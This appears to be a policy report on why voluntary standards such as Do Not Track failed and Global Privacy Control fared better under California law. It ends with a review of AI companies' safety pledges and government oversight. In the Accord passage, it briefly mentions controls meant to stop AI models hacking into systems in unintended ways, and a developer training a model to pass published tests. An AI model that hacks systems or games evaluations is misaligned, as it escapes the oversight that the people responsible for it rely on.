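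On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless users turned it off. Microsoft said it wanted to help people protect their identity and privacy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Advertisers Shatter Microsoft’s ‘Do Not Track’ Plans* (2012). The Digital Advertising Alliance objected the same day. In June, W3C's group agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default.

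The advertisers argued that a setting users had not chosen did not show what those users wanted. In a statement that October, quoted in Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*, the DAA said, "Machine-driven do not track does not represent user choice". It added that the bodies enforcing its rules would not penalise companies for ignoring automatic signals. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA) complained that people would lose personalised content before they could judge whether they valued it. The DAA's lawyer warned that the default threatened the free services that advertising paid for.

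Roy Fielding, an Adobe scientist and an editor of the W3C specification, wrote a patch that made Apache ignore the signal if it came from Internet Explorer 10. Apache is software that websites use to send out their pages, and about 60% of them used it at the time (The Register, *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting*, 2012). Fielding reasoned that the signal could protect people only if recipients believed that "a real human being" had set it (IAPP, *Web software to ignore DNT by default setting*, 2012). But his patch could not detect who had set the signal, so it also discarded the signal from Internet Explorer users who had chosen it (Webster, *Apache HTTP Server set to ignore IE10 Do Not Track request*, 2012).

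Microsoft had defenders, and many observers thought its browser complied with the W3C's draft, according to MediaPost's *Can Apache's Do-Not-Track Killer Survive?*. By then, Microsoft had changed its plan so that Windows 8 setup would tell people the recommended settings turned the signal on and let them choose differently. The final specification permits a browser to ask for a preference at first use, or to include the signal in a general privacy setting the user picks. It is debatable whether accepting a recommended setting is a deliberate choice. Two members of Congress, Joe Barton and Edward Markey, accused the DAA of putting "profits over privacy", according to The Next Web's *US Congress’ Privacy Caucus says DAA’s anti-‘Do Not Track’ stance* (2012).

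Fielding was right that a voluntary signal depends on the goodwill of those who receive it, and a company is more likely to respect a request that it thinks is sincere. But most people leave their browser's settings alone, so a missing signal doesn't show that a user agreed to tracking any more than a default signal shows that they objected. The advertisers still treated a missing signal as permission, while refusing to count a default signal as an objection.

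They seem to have worried about the number of signals as well as whether users had chosen to send them. In July 2013 Mike Zaneis, general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, told W3C's group that 20–25% of users were sending the signal and that his members expected the figure to approach 50% soon. He explained that the industry had at first been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out from its own programme, but "That is no longer tenable." Wiley reported predictions that the figure would exceed 50%, and possibly 80%, because antivirus programs, browser add-ons and even Wi-Fi routers could insert the signal without asking anyone.

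Alex Fowler of Mozilla asked for published evidence of this spread, and the chairs found no agreement on the facts. If the prediction was right, the industry had a fair complaint about signals from routers and antivirus software. Still, Zaneis's account suggests companies were comfortable with Do Not Track while they expected few people to use it.

Microsoft stopped sending the signal by default in April 2015, but W3C still found too little adoption four years later. If the default had been the main obstacle, companies might have started to honour Do Not Track after the change. The default is therefore a poor explanation for the whole failure, though it may still have done harm, since the reversal may have come too late to restore trust.

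### The July 2013 decision

By the summer of 2013, the W3C's group had two rival texts, the DAA's proposal and the "June draft", which co-chair Peter Swire had put together as his best guess at a possible consensus. On 15 July, Swire and his co-chair, Matthias Schunter, chose the June draft as the basis for further work, and they published their reasons the next day.

The DAA did propose that companies move raw browsing records through three stages, called red, yellow and green. Companies would remove some identifying details at the yellow stage and the remaining links to the person at the green stage. Market research would have to use yellow data, whereas the DAA's existing rules allowed it to use raw data. Supporters argued that the proposal better balanced privacy with the free, ad-funded web, and that companies would adopt it widely but mostly refuse to adopt the June draft.

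The chairs had several reasons for rejecting it:

- It would not have made the signal change anything about either targeting or collection. The group had broadly accepted that a standard should make a significant difference to existing practice.
- Its definition of tracking left out interest scores, and with them most of the limits that the group had spent two years drafting.
- Members had shown credible ways to work back from supposedly anonymous data to a person's browsing. At the yellow stage, a company would still hold the information it needed to do so.
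- People who turned on Do Not Track would not expect to go on seeing targeted ads. The group itself had needed two conference calls and many emails to understand the proposed definition.

Some of the objections came from businesses. David Singer of Apple thought the new definition was too loose and marked a sharp change of direction. Chris Pedigo of the Online Publishers Association, which represented websites that sell advertising space, objected that third parties could keep targeting people who had turned on the signal. Aleecia McDonald, a former co-chair, pointed out that the proposal restricted companies less than the DAA's existing opt-out did.

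The chairs' answer on adoption was weaker. They noted that the browser makers Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla supported the June draft, but browser makers only had to send the signal. The advertising companies that had to obey it had just said they wouldn't obey this version. A week after the decision, the law firm Perkins Coie (2013) called consensus "uncertain at best". The industry correctly predicted low adoption, but its own members did much to cause it.

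The chairs therefore had to choose between a standard that companies would adopt because it required little and a stricter one that they would ignore. Mike O'Neill, a member from a small software company, called the first a "null" standard. W3C had no power to make companies follow the stricter one.

### Two accounts of the breakdown

The DAA then announced that it would leave and set up its own group to work on a browser-based tool. Between 18 September and 9 October 2013, W3C polled the remaining members on whether to carry on. Forty-three responded and 66 did not vote, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt*. Twenty supported disbanding the group and 22 opposed it, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates, Online Advertisers Want Online Tracking Talks To End*, with both advertisers and privacy advocates voting to disband.

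The industry says the process failed. Lou Mastria, the DAA's managing director, complained that the group had very little to show for two years of meetings. The Network Advertising Initiative, an association of online advertising companies, withdrew after three years. In *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C "Do Not Track" Process*, it described the talks as full of "substantive and procedural flaws" and noted that nearly 70 participants had dwindled to barely a dozen. It complained that those who remained represented only a small part of the industry and had competitive interests in the outcome.

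The advocates agreed that the talks had failed but put more of the blame on the industry. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who later became a co-chair, wrote that both sides had made real concessions over the years. He argued that, until the DAA's proposal reopened the question, everyone had understood that the signal would at least turn off targeted ads. Jonathan Mayer of Stanford similarly complained that the proposal would have made much of the group's work on permitted uses irrelevant. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog objected that the DAA had deleted a modest limit on unique identifiers without explaining why.

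Both accounts have some support. The group missed deadlines and changed chairs, and even Jeff Chester, a privacy campaigner, called its process "a farce". Several advocates also refused to accept any standard that did not address unique identifiers. But Zaneis's explanation confirms Brookman's main point, that the industry withdrew an earlier offer. Better procedures might have exposed the deadlock sooner, but they would not have given advertisers a reason to accept the cost.

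Brookman warned during the poll that if the group gave up, browser makers would block trackers, trackers would turn to methods that users could not detect, and legislatures might pass hasty and contradictory laws. The group narrowly survived, but by early 2020 Safari, Firefox and Microsoft's Edge all restricted tracking anyway, without asking websites to cooperate.

### The industry's alternative: AdChoices

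Advertisers could cite their own opt-out programme. Under the DAA's rules, companies put a small blue icon, usually labelled "AdChoices", beside targeted ads. People who clicked it could reach a page for opting out of targeted ads from individual companies or from all those listed. Each chosen company then replaced its numbered cookie with an "opt-out cookie", which signalled that the company should show generic ads in that browser.

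The method had weaknesses. People who cleared their cookies, often to protect their privacy, also deleted their opt-outs. The DAA offered a browser add-on to prevent this, but users had to install it separately. The programme covered only participating companies, and a company could keep tracking people after they opted out.

Mastria told Congress in 2013 that companies displayed the icon more than a trillion times a month and that 23.5 million people had visited the DAA's sites. Brookman replied that fewer than two million had opted out, in a country of over 300 million. The DAA's supporters took the low figure as a sign that people who learned about targeted advertising often decided they didn't mind it.

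Cranor's user studies suggest another explanation. In August 2011 her team interviewed 48 internet users from the Pittsburgh area, and none of them knew the icon. Some did not realise they could click it, and others thought clicking might bring more ads. Each participant then tried one of nine privacy tools, including the DAA's opt-out page and the browsers' own settings. Most said they wanted to block most or all behavioural advertising and believed they had done so, but many were wrong. The sample was small and local, though a much larger online survey by her team also found that people did not recognise the icon and were unlikely to click it.

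By comparison, about 23% of US adults had turned on Do Not Track in 2018, according to DuckDuckGo, a company that makes privacy tools. Microsoft had stopped turning it on by default by then, so that figure is better evidence of what people wanted than the industry's 2013 count. Far more people apparently used a browser setting than a programme that required them to find an icon and rely on a cookie.

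AdChoices had some enforcement, which P3P lacked. When Cranor's team checked member companies in 2011, most complied only partly, but compliance improved between spring and summer. That November the Better Business Bureau, which monitored the programme, named six companies that had broken the rules, and all six took steps to comply. The industry could therefore police its members when it wanted to, but it chose to enforce a weaker rule than the one Do Not Track's supporters had in mind.

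### Few takers, and the end of the work

A few well-known sites honoured Do Not Track, including Twitter, Reddit, Pinterest and Medium. Twitter stopped in May 2017, saying that an industry-standard approach "did not materialize". Reddit also stopped, saying that there was no accepted standard for responding to the signal. Pinterest and Medium still honoured it in 2020.

The lack of a final standard was a real difficulty, but only a partial excuse for ignoring Do Not Track. W3C had published detailed rules as a candidate standard in April 2016, and any site could have adopted them. Sites were waiting for a full standard, but W3C needed evidence of adoption before it could approve one. A company that wanted to honour the signal could have done so without waiting, as Twitter had for several years, but one that preferred to keep tracking had no reason to.

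EFF tried to give companies a reason to honor Do Not Track. Its browser add-on, Privacy Badger, blocked third parties that seemed to be tracking people but unblocked any that published a promise to respect Do Not Track. Hoyt found that the idea had not caught on with advertisers. The reward was probably too small, because it applied only to people who had installed the add-on.

W3C made one more attempt to find a use for the signal. Its *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2017) gave the group the task of showing how the signal could help sites manage the consent that European privacy law required. More than five years after its first meeting, the group no longer planned to prescribe how sites should respect a user's preference, the question that had divided it.

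The work ended on 17 January 2019. Jia (2019) announced the closure for W3C and explained that "adoption has not proceeded". The final specification mentions insufficient deployment and a lack of planned support from browsers, third parties and the wider web. While drafting that explanation, Fielding quoted an email from Wendy Seltzer of W3C, who wrote that too few sites had been willing to adopt the specification and that browser makers had stopped developing their side of it.

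### California's law, and the browsers' retreat

Since 1 January 2014, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information about people's activities over time and across different sites to disclose in their privacy policies how they respond to Do Not Track signals. The law does not require them to honour the signal, so a site can comply by stating that it ignores the signal, as Reddit does.

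This kind of disclosure shows that a company ignores the signal but does little to discourage it from doing so. It may also protect the company legally. Cranor doubted that the FTC had authority to enforce compliance with the industry's privacy programmes unless a company misrepresented its practices, and a company that openly ignores the signal isn't misrepresenting them. Bills in Congress to make companies obey Do Not Track failed. Some US states have since required companies to obey Global Privacy Control, a later signal of the same type.

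Browser makers eventually dropped the setting too. Apple removed it from Safari in March 2019, partly because only some browsers sent the signal, so trackers could use it to help tell browsers apart ("fingerprinting"). Firefox, the first major browser to offer the setting, removed it in February 2025.

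## What changed when the law backed a browser privacy signal?

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser signal much like Do Not Track, except that California and several other US states require businesses to obey it. Companies accused of ignoring it have paid California up to about $3 million each, and more websites seem to respond to it now than in 2022. But in the best measurements, more than half of tested sites still did not fully honour it. Legal backing is probably the main reason GPC has done better than Do Not Track, although GPC is also a narrower request and arrived when companies already had opt-out systems.

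### Almost the same signal, with a legal meaning

A browser with GPC turned on adds the header "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request and makes the same signal available to scripts on the page. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) allows no other value, so GPC has no equivalent of Do Not Track's "DNT: 0", which meant the user accepted tracking. A site doesn't have to reply, but it can publish a file stating that it supports the signal.

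The GPC signal differs from Do Not Track mainly in what it means. An earlier draft, W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2024), defines it as a way for people to assert any legal rights they have to stop companies from selling their data, sharing it with third parties or using it for targeted advertising across sites. Where no law applies, the 2025 draft lets each site's operator decide how to interpret the signal. W3C therefore left legislatures to settle the kind of question that had divided its Do Not Track group.

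California gave browser privacy signals legal force through the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and later amendments. Under the Act, a company "sells" personal data if it transfers the data for money or anything else of value. It "shares" the data if it transfers them for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses, whether or not anyone pays. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, a briefing for the state's privacy regulator by Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), quotes the rule that a business must treat such a signal as a valid request to opt out of both selling and sharing.

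The woman in the earlier example reads a review of an off-road vehicle on a newspaper's site and then visits a recipe site. If she lives in California and has turned on GPC, the newspaper can still record what she read and suggest similar articles. It can also send data to the advertising network if the network acts only as its service provider. But it can't let the network use her visit to the newspaper's site to pick an ad for her on the recipe site. GPC is therefore closer to the advertisers' old "Do Not Target" position than to the advocates' "Do Not Collect", although that comparison is an inference from the rules.

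W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), the record of a technical review of Global Privacy Control (GPC), lists five states whose laws require sites to honour it: California, Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control’s Not-So-Simple Implementation* puts the number at ten by the end of 2025, counting laws that call for GPC or a similar signal.

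Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox already offer GPC. By 1 January 2027, every desktop and mobile browser must offer Californians an opt-out signal, according to CalPrivacy's *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026). The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 566*, protects browser makers from liability if a website ignores the signal.

### From Sephora to Hertz

California brought its first public case over GPC in August 2022, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. The next case among the examples listed in the 2026 briefing came almost three years later, and cases have since become more frequent. The table combines those examples with three cases from November 2026. The amounts for Sephora and Disney come from Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*, and most of the others come from the regulator's announcements.

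| Date | Company | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million |
| July 2025 | Healthline, a health publisher | $1.55 million |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply, a rural retailer | $1.35 million |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets to school sports | $1.1 million |
| November 2026 | FedEx | $2.975 million |
| November 2026 | Polaris, a vehicle maker | $910,986 |
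| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million |

The FedEx case is the closest parallel to false P3P policies. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) alleged that FedEx falsely stated that it did not sell or share personal information while taking part in behavioural advertising. It also alleged that FedEx failed to honour opt-out signals and that its cookie controls did not work properly (*Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*, 2026). Regulators had taken no public action over false P3P policies by 2012, but CalPrivacy fined FedEx partly over an allegedly false statement about much the same subject.

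Polaris shows how a regulator can catch a company without relying on the company's statements. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reported that CalPrivacy observed a Meta tracking pixel, code that reports visits to Meta, running after a visitor clicked "Decline All". The joint investigation also led to Minnesota's first case under its own privacy law.

The orders may matter as much as the fines. Hertz must list its tracking technologies, test every quarter whether opt-outs work on different browsers and devices, and publish how many opt-out requests arrive through browser signals. The clothing company Filson paid only $217,987 because it could not afford a multimillion-dollar fine. But CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) describes an order for Filson to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data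 with advertising technology companies until it can certify that it complies. Such an order could cost a company that relies on online advertising more than the fine.

These cases are limited evidence. The companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, and several cases also covered other privacy failures. California's much larger $12.75 million settlement with General Motors concerned data from connected cars, so it provides little evidence about browser signals.

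### How many sites comply

The most detailed measurements come from the research group of Sebastian Zimmeck, a computer scientist at Wesleyan University and an editor of the GPC specification. For *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025), Hausladen, Wang and colleagues tested 11,708 sites in December 2023, February 2024 and April 2024. They looked for "privacy strings", mostly short codes that tell advertising companies and other third parties whether a visitor has opted out.

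The researchers' program loaded each site through a Los Angeles internet address and read its strings. It then sent a GPC signal, reloaded the site and checked whether the strings recorded an opt-out. The researchers compared the program's results with their own observations on 100 sites and found no errors.

About 90% of the sites that the program could analyse contained code from companies that probably buy or collect personal data. Only about a third of those sites used any of the four types of string that the program could read. Of that third, 44% recorded the opt-out in every string in December 2023, 43% in February and 45% in April. In April, another 45% recorded it in none of their strings, and the rest recorded it in only some.

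The true rate of compliance could be higher or lower. Most sites that seemed to sell or share data had no readable string, but some of them may honour GPC in another way. The law also exempts many small businesses. Hausladen and colleagues estimated that only 47–62% of the sites that seemed to sell or share data had enough Californian visitors for the law to cover them by visitor count. The rate could be lower because a string only passes on the user's request, and an advertising company can ignore it.

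Some of the failures were accidents. All 192 of the publisher Raptive's sites in the sample failed because the code that looked for GPC ran too late on a visitor's first page. Raptive fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Correcting for the fault raises the April 2024 share of sites recording an opt-out from sales in the newest type of string from 15% to 36%. The researchers advised regulators to concentrate on big publishers because one repair can fix hundreds of sites.

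Compliance seems to have improved since the first case. An earlier study by Zimmeck's group found that 12% of sites respected GPC in August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement. That study chose its sites differently, so the rise from 12% to 44% is only a rough measure of the change. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, reports that the failure rate in its own tests fell from 75% in 2023 to 69% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026), which Zimmeck co-wrote, describes compliance as "improving steadily, albeit slowly".

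A more recent audit had bleaker results. The firm webXray scanned 7,587 sites popular in California, with and without GPC, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that 55% of the sites set advertising cookies even when users had opted out. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) gives failure rates of 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft.

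The companies dispute these results. Google said the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes even when it receives a GPC signal. Microsoft has a point, since a cookie does not prove that anyone sold or shared data. WebXray also has a reason to find violations, because it markets its tool to lawyers looking for them. Still, the academic crawl also found that non-compliance is common, and a lot of it would probably remain even if many of the cookies were harmless.

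Companies' own declarations are more favourable. By August 2026, more than 385,000 websites had published the file declaring support for GPC, according to W3C. Amazon, which once sent browsers the meaningless P3P code "AMZN", reported receiving about 349.5 million requests to opt out of behavioural advertising in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC turned on. These figures show that companies now acknowledge the signal, but not what happens to the data afterwards.

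### A German court gives Do Not Track a legal meaning

In October 2023 a Berlin court ruled on a case that the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) had brought against LinkedIn, which told users on its website that it ignored Do Not Track signals. The court found that statement misleading because it implied that the signals had no legal effect. European data protection law lets people use automated means to object to the processing of their data, and according to vzbv, the court held that a Do Not Track signal was a valid objection.

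The ruling was narrower than some headlines implied. Meyer (2023), in *The ‘Do Not Track’ saga is not over*, pointed out that the court only barred LinkedIn from suggesting that it was free to ignore the signal, and did not order the company to honour it. LinkedIn said it would appeal.

The case is still useful because the court applied an existing right to a signal that nobody had changed. The same sort of statement that satisfied California's disclosure law misled consumers in Germany, because it appeared to deny a right that European law gave them.

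### Was it the law, or something else?

Kochar and colleagues argue that P3P and Do Not Track failed because they lacked enforcement, and that GPC corrects this. In 2026, a member of W3C's technical review group asked how GPC differed from Do Not Track, and another member replied that GPC had a law directly attached to it. But several things besides legal backing changed between the earlier standards and GPC.

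GPC has a narrower meaning than Do Not Track. TechRadar's *Do-Not-Track is back on track* quotes the view that a request not to sell or share data is much easier to understand than a request not to track. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* reports a survey in which 81% of participants understood what GPC does. Honouring GPC also costs companies less than a ban on collecting data would. Yet advertisers withdrew their offer to honour even a narrow version of Do Not Track once they expected many people to use it. In the same survey, 94% of participants said they would turn GPC on, so advertisers would probably have resisted a voluntary version of it too.

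GPC also came later and had two advantages that California law created. By the time it arrived, companies that sold data already had to put a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on their home pages, so they had some system for handling opt-outs. An amendment that took effect in 2023 then let companies drop the link if they respected automated signals, a small reward for doing so.

The argument over default settings also came to matter much less. W3C's 2025 draft allows people to express their preference by using a tool that sends GPC by default. Under California's rules, a business that receives a valid signal now has less freedom to decide whether the user meant it.

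A similar law might have achieved much less without people able to test websites. California has a specialised privacy agency, and its announcements credit research technologists who helped with the investigations. California, Colorado and Connecticut launched a joint investigation in 2025. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned clients that the periods in which companies could fix violations without penalty had expired long ago in all three states.

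Researchers could run a cleaner test by visiting the same sites from California and from a state that doesn't require sites to honor GPC, sending only Do Not Track, only GPC or neither. Chrome still offered Do Not Track in July 2026, so sites continue to receive both signals. Finding that sites obeyed GPC only in states that require it would be strong evidence of the law's effect. The crawls described above did not make this comparison, and it would be imperfect because some companies extend California's opt-out to people elsewhere.

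The evidence so far supports, with moderate confidence, the view that law was the main cause of the change. There is stronger evidence that a legal duty does not guarantee compliance. Sephora was already required to obey GPC before its settlement, and only 12% of the sites studied in the month of the settlement respected the signal.

### A simple comparison of payoffs

An illustrative model, made for this report with invented numbers, helps explain why companies behaved differently in the three cases. A company gains *b* by claiming to comply, actually complying costs it *c*, and the expected penalty for a false claim is *L*. The company therefore gets *b* − *c* if it complies, *b* − *L* if it claims falsely, and 0 if it abstains, making no claim and doing nothing.

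For P3P, suppose *b* is 10, because a satisfactory policy got a company's cookies past Internet Explorer's filter, while *c* is 6 and *L* is only 1. For Do Not Track, *b* falls to 0, since hardly anyone rewarded companies for honouring it. The GPC case uses the same numbers as Do Not Track but adds an expected penalty of 8 for any company that ignores the signal, whether or not it also makes a false claim.

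| Case | Comply | Claim falsely | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | Claim falsely |
| Do Not Track | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | Abstain |
| GPC | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 − 1 − 8 = −9 | −8 | Comply |

A larger reward would have drawn more companies to P3P without making them more honest. Raising *b* from 10 to 20 adds 10 to the payoffs from both complying and lying, so the payoff from lying is still higher by 5. Complying has the higher payoff when *L* is greater than *c*, which is the reasoning behind Cranor's warning that rewards need enforcement.

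Punishing false claims would not have saved Do Not Track either. Even if *L* were 100, a company could avoid the penalty by promising nothing, and its payoff would still be 0. Only a penalty for ignoring the signal, or a reward larger than the cost of complying, changes that choice. Laws against deception can therefore make companies keep their promises, but they can also discourage them from making any.

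The model predicts that every company will comply with GPC, which is wrong. One reason is that the chance of being fined is small, which lowers the expected penalty (the size of a fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it). The seven cases between July 2025 and November 2026 brought in about $12.2 million, or roughly $9 million a year. Divided among the 1,598 sites that recorded no opt-out in the April 2024 crawl, that is less than $6,000 a site each year. This figure is crude because it leaves out legal fees, private lawsuits and the cost of obeying an order, and large companies face a much higher risk than small ones. But it fits Hausladen and colleagues' suggestion that some businesses think the risk of non-compliance is low. If the expected penalty in the model fell from 8 to 5, companies would again do better by abstaining than by complying.

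The model also assumes that companies choose deliberately and know how to comply. Raptive's fault was unintentional, and such mistakes are easy to make on a typical page. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University explained to CalPrivacy that pages load their parts one by one, so the software handling opt-outs may load after the trackers it is supposed to restrict. GPC reduces this problem because it is available from the first request, but only for sites and third parties that check it in time.

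### How a disputed term weakens a penalty

A regulator has to prove a breach before it can punish it. Suppose the penalty for a proven false claim is 20. If the promise is clear and the regulator has a 40% chance of detecting and proving a breach, *L* is 8. If the company can point to another plausible meaning of its promise, the chance might fall to 5% and *L* to 1. With the P3P numbers, that drop alone makes lying more profitable than complying.

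Under the advertising industry's 2013 proposal for Do Not Track, for example, a company could have kept its interest scores and still said that it had stopped tracking. A regulator would have struggled to call that statement false because W3C's own members disagreed about what "tracking" meant. A loose definition also lowers *c*, because a company can comply with the cheapest reading.

Under California's definition of sharing, a company cannot defend itself by showing that nobody paid for the data. The definition still leaves room for argument, as the dispute over Microsoft's operational cookies shows. The drawback of such precision is that tying GPC to specific US laws might limit its adoption in the rest of the world, which is partly why W3C's reviewers declared themselves "satisfied, but with concerns" in October 2026.

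### Weighing the three causes

Across the privacy cases, lack of enforcement is the best supported of the three suspected causes of failure. P3P had a fairly workable vocabulary, and companies had a strong incentive to adopt it, but many used it to make false statements. GPC, like Do Not Track, offers companies little commercial benefit, yet they have complied with it more. Even AdChoices, the industry's own programme, got better results when someone checked its members and named those that broke its rules.

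Disputed definitions seem to matter mainly because they make enforcement harder. W3C published detailed rules for Do Not Track in 2016, but few sites adopted them, so clear terms achieve little by themselves. California supplied both clear terms and enforcement for Global Privacy Control (GPC), so we can't tell from that case how well enforcement would work without clear terms.

Weak incentives are harder to rank separately from weak enforcement, since a fine is itself an incentive. Cranor ranked weak incentives first among the causes of P3P's failure, while Kochar and colleagues emphasise enforcement, but the two views are compatible. The expected penalty has to be larger when a company gains less from keeping a promise or when keeping it costs more. That may be why only about a third of US government sites had P3P policies in 2006, even though the law required them to post machine-readable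 privacy policies.

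## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept it?

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish safety policies and, most recently, hire outside auditors. They have a fairly good record of publishing the policies, though several have since rewritten theirs. There is much less evidence about whether they do the promised work inside the company. The fullest study of the 2023 promises found public evidence that the average company had kept 54% of what it promised.

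| Commitment | Who made it | Main promises | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Test models, secure them and report on them | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks exceed its limits | None, though anyone could see whether a framework appeared |
| Pre-release testing, August 2026 | Companies at a White House meeting | Let officials examine some models before release | Government review under unpublished rules |
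| The Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Set up internal controls and have them audited | An auditor that the company hires |

### Eight promises to the White House

The White House collected the first set of promises in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, and Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

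There were eight commitments. The companies said they would:

1. attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), and have outsiders do the same;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to run a copy of the model;
4. reward outsiders who report security flaws;
5. help people identify AI-generated content;
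6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. use AI to work on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best, such as GPT-4. Read literally, it required nothing of a company whose new model was slightly less powerful than a rival's. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

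The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but that did not cancel the companies' commitments. However, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises or report progress to the public.

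### Seoul, and a deadline in Paris

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were most of the large American developers, including Elon Musk's xAI, and companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

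This went further than the 2023 promises, since it could require a company to stop. But each company chose its own limits, and no government could penalise a company that ignored them.

Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit, reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all issued frameworks, Google DeepMind had updated its own, and OpenAI had published a progress report on its commitments. He saw this as a sign that the industry took its promises seriously. It is good evidence that companies will meet a public deadline for a document, but little evidence about whether they would hold back a profitable model, which would cost them much more.

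### Government testing under private rules

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary system for the government to review certain "covered frontier models" before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. That August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House and agreed to the resulting framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

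Most of what outsiders know about the framework therefore comes from leaks. Developers can reportedly hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in as close to its final form as possible. Officials from several parts of the government then examine it in a high-security environment, and the company's staff may have only limited access to it while they do. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither condition was clearly defined. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download.

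Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. Keeping the tests secret may be justified, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test, but that would not justify keeping the rest of the rules secret. Someone who doesn't know which models qualify can't tell whether a company has skipped a review. With P3P, by contrast, researchers could collect websites' policies and check them against a public standard.

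People with very different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the job publicly.

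### The Accord's one page

Trump posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his social media site, Truth Social, on 29 September 2026. Its text fills one page, and a second page holds the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control and auditing that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

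1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
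4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord sets no penalty for breaking any of these commitments, but it leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). When reporters asked Trump whether the agreement was binding, he called it "morally" binding.

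Some sources list xAI among the six signatories and others list SpaceX, because Musk signed as the head of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, attended the White House meeting but did not sign this document, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The document is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which can make it look like two agreements.

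Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the Accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Griffin had complained in 2023 that civil society had almost no part in writing that year's pledges. If the reports are right, her complaint applies even more strongly to the Accord, which one of its signatories wrote in about a week.

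Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies already did, or had already promised, some of the steps. External red-teaming, for example, was among the 2023 commitments. The main additions seem to be the auditor and the board committee, neither of which was on that list.

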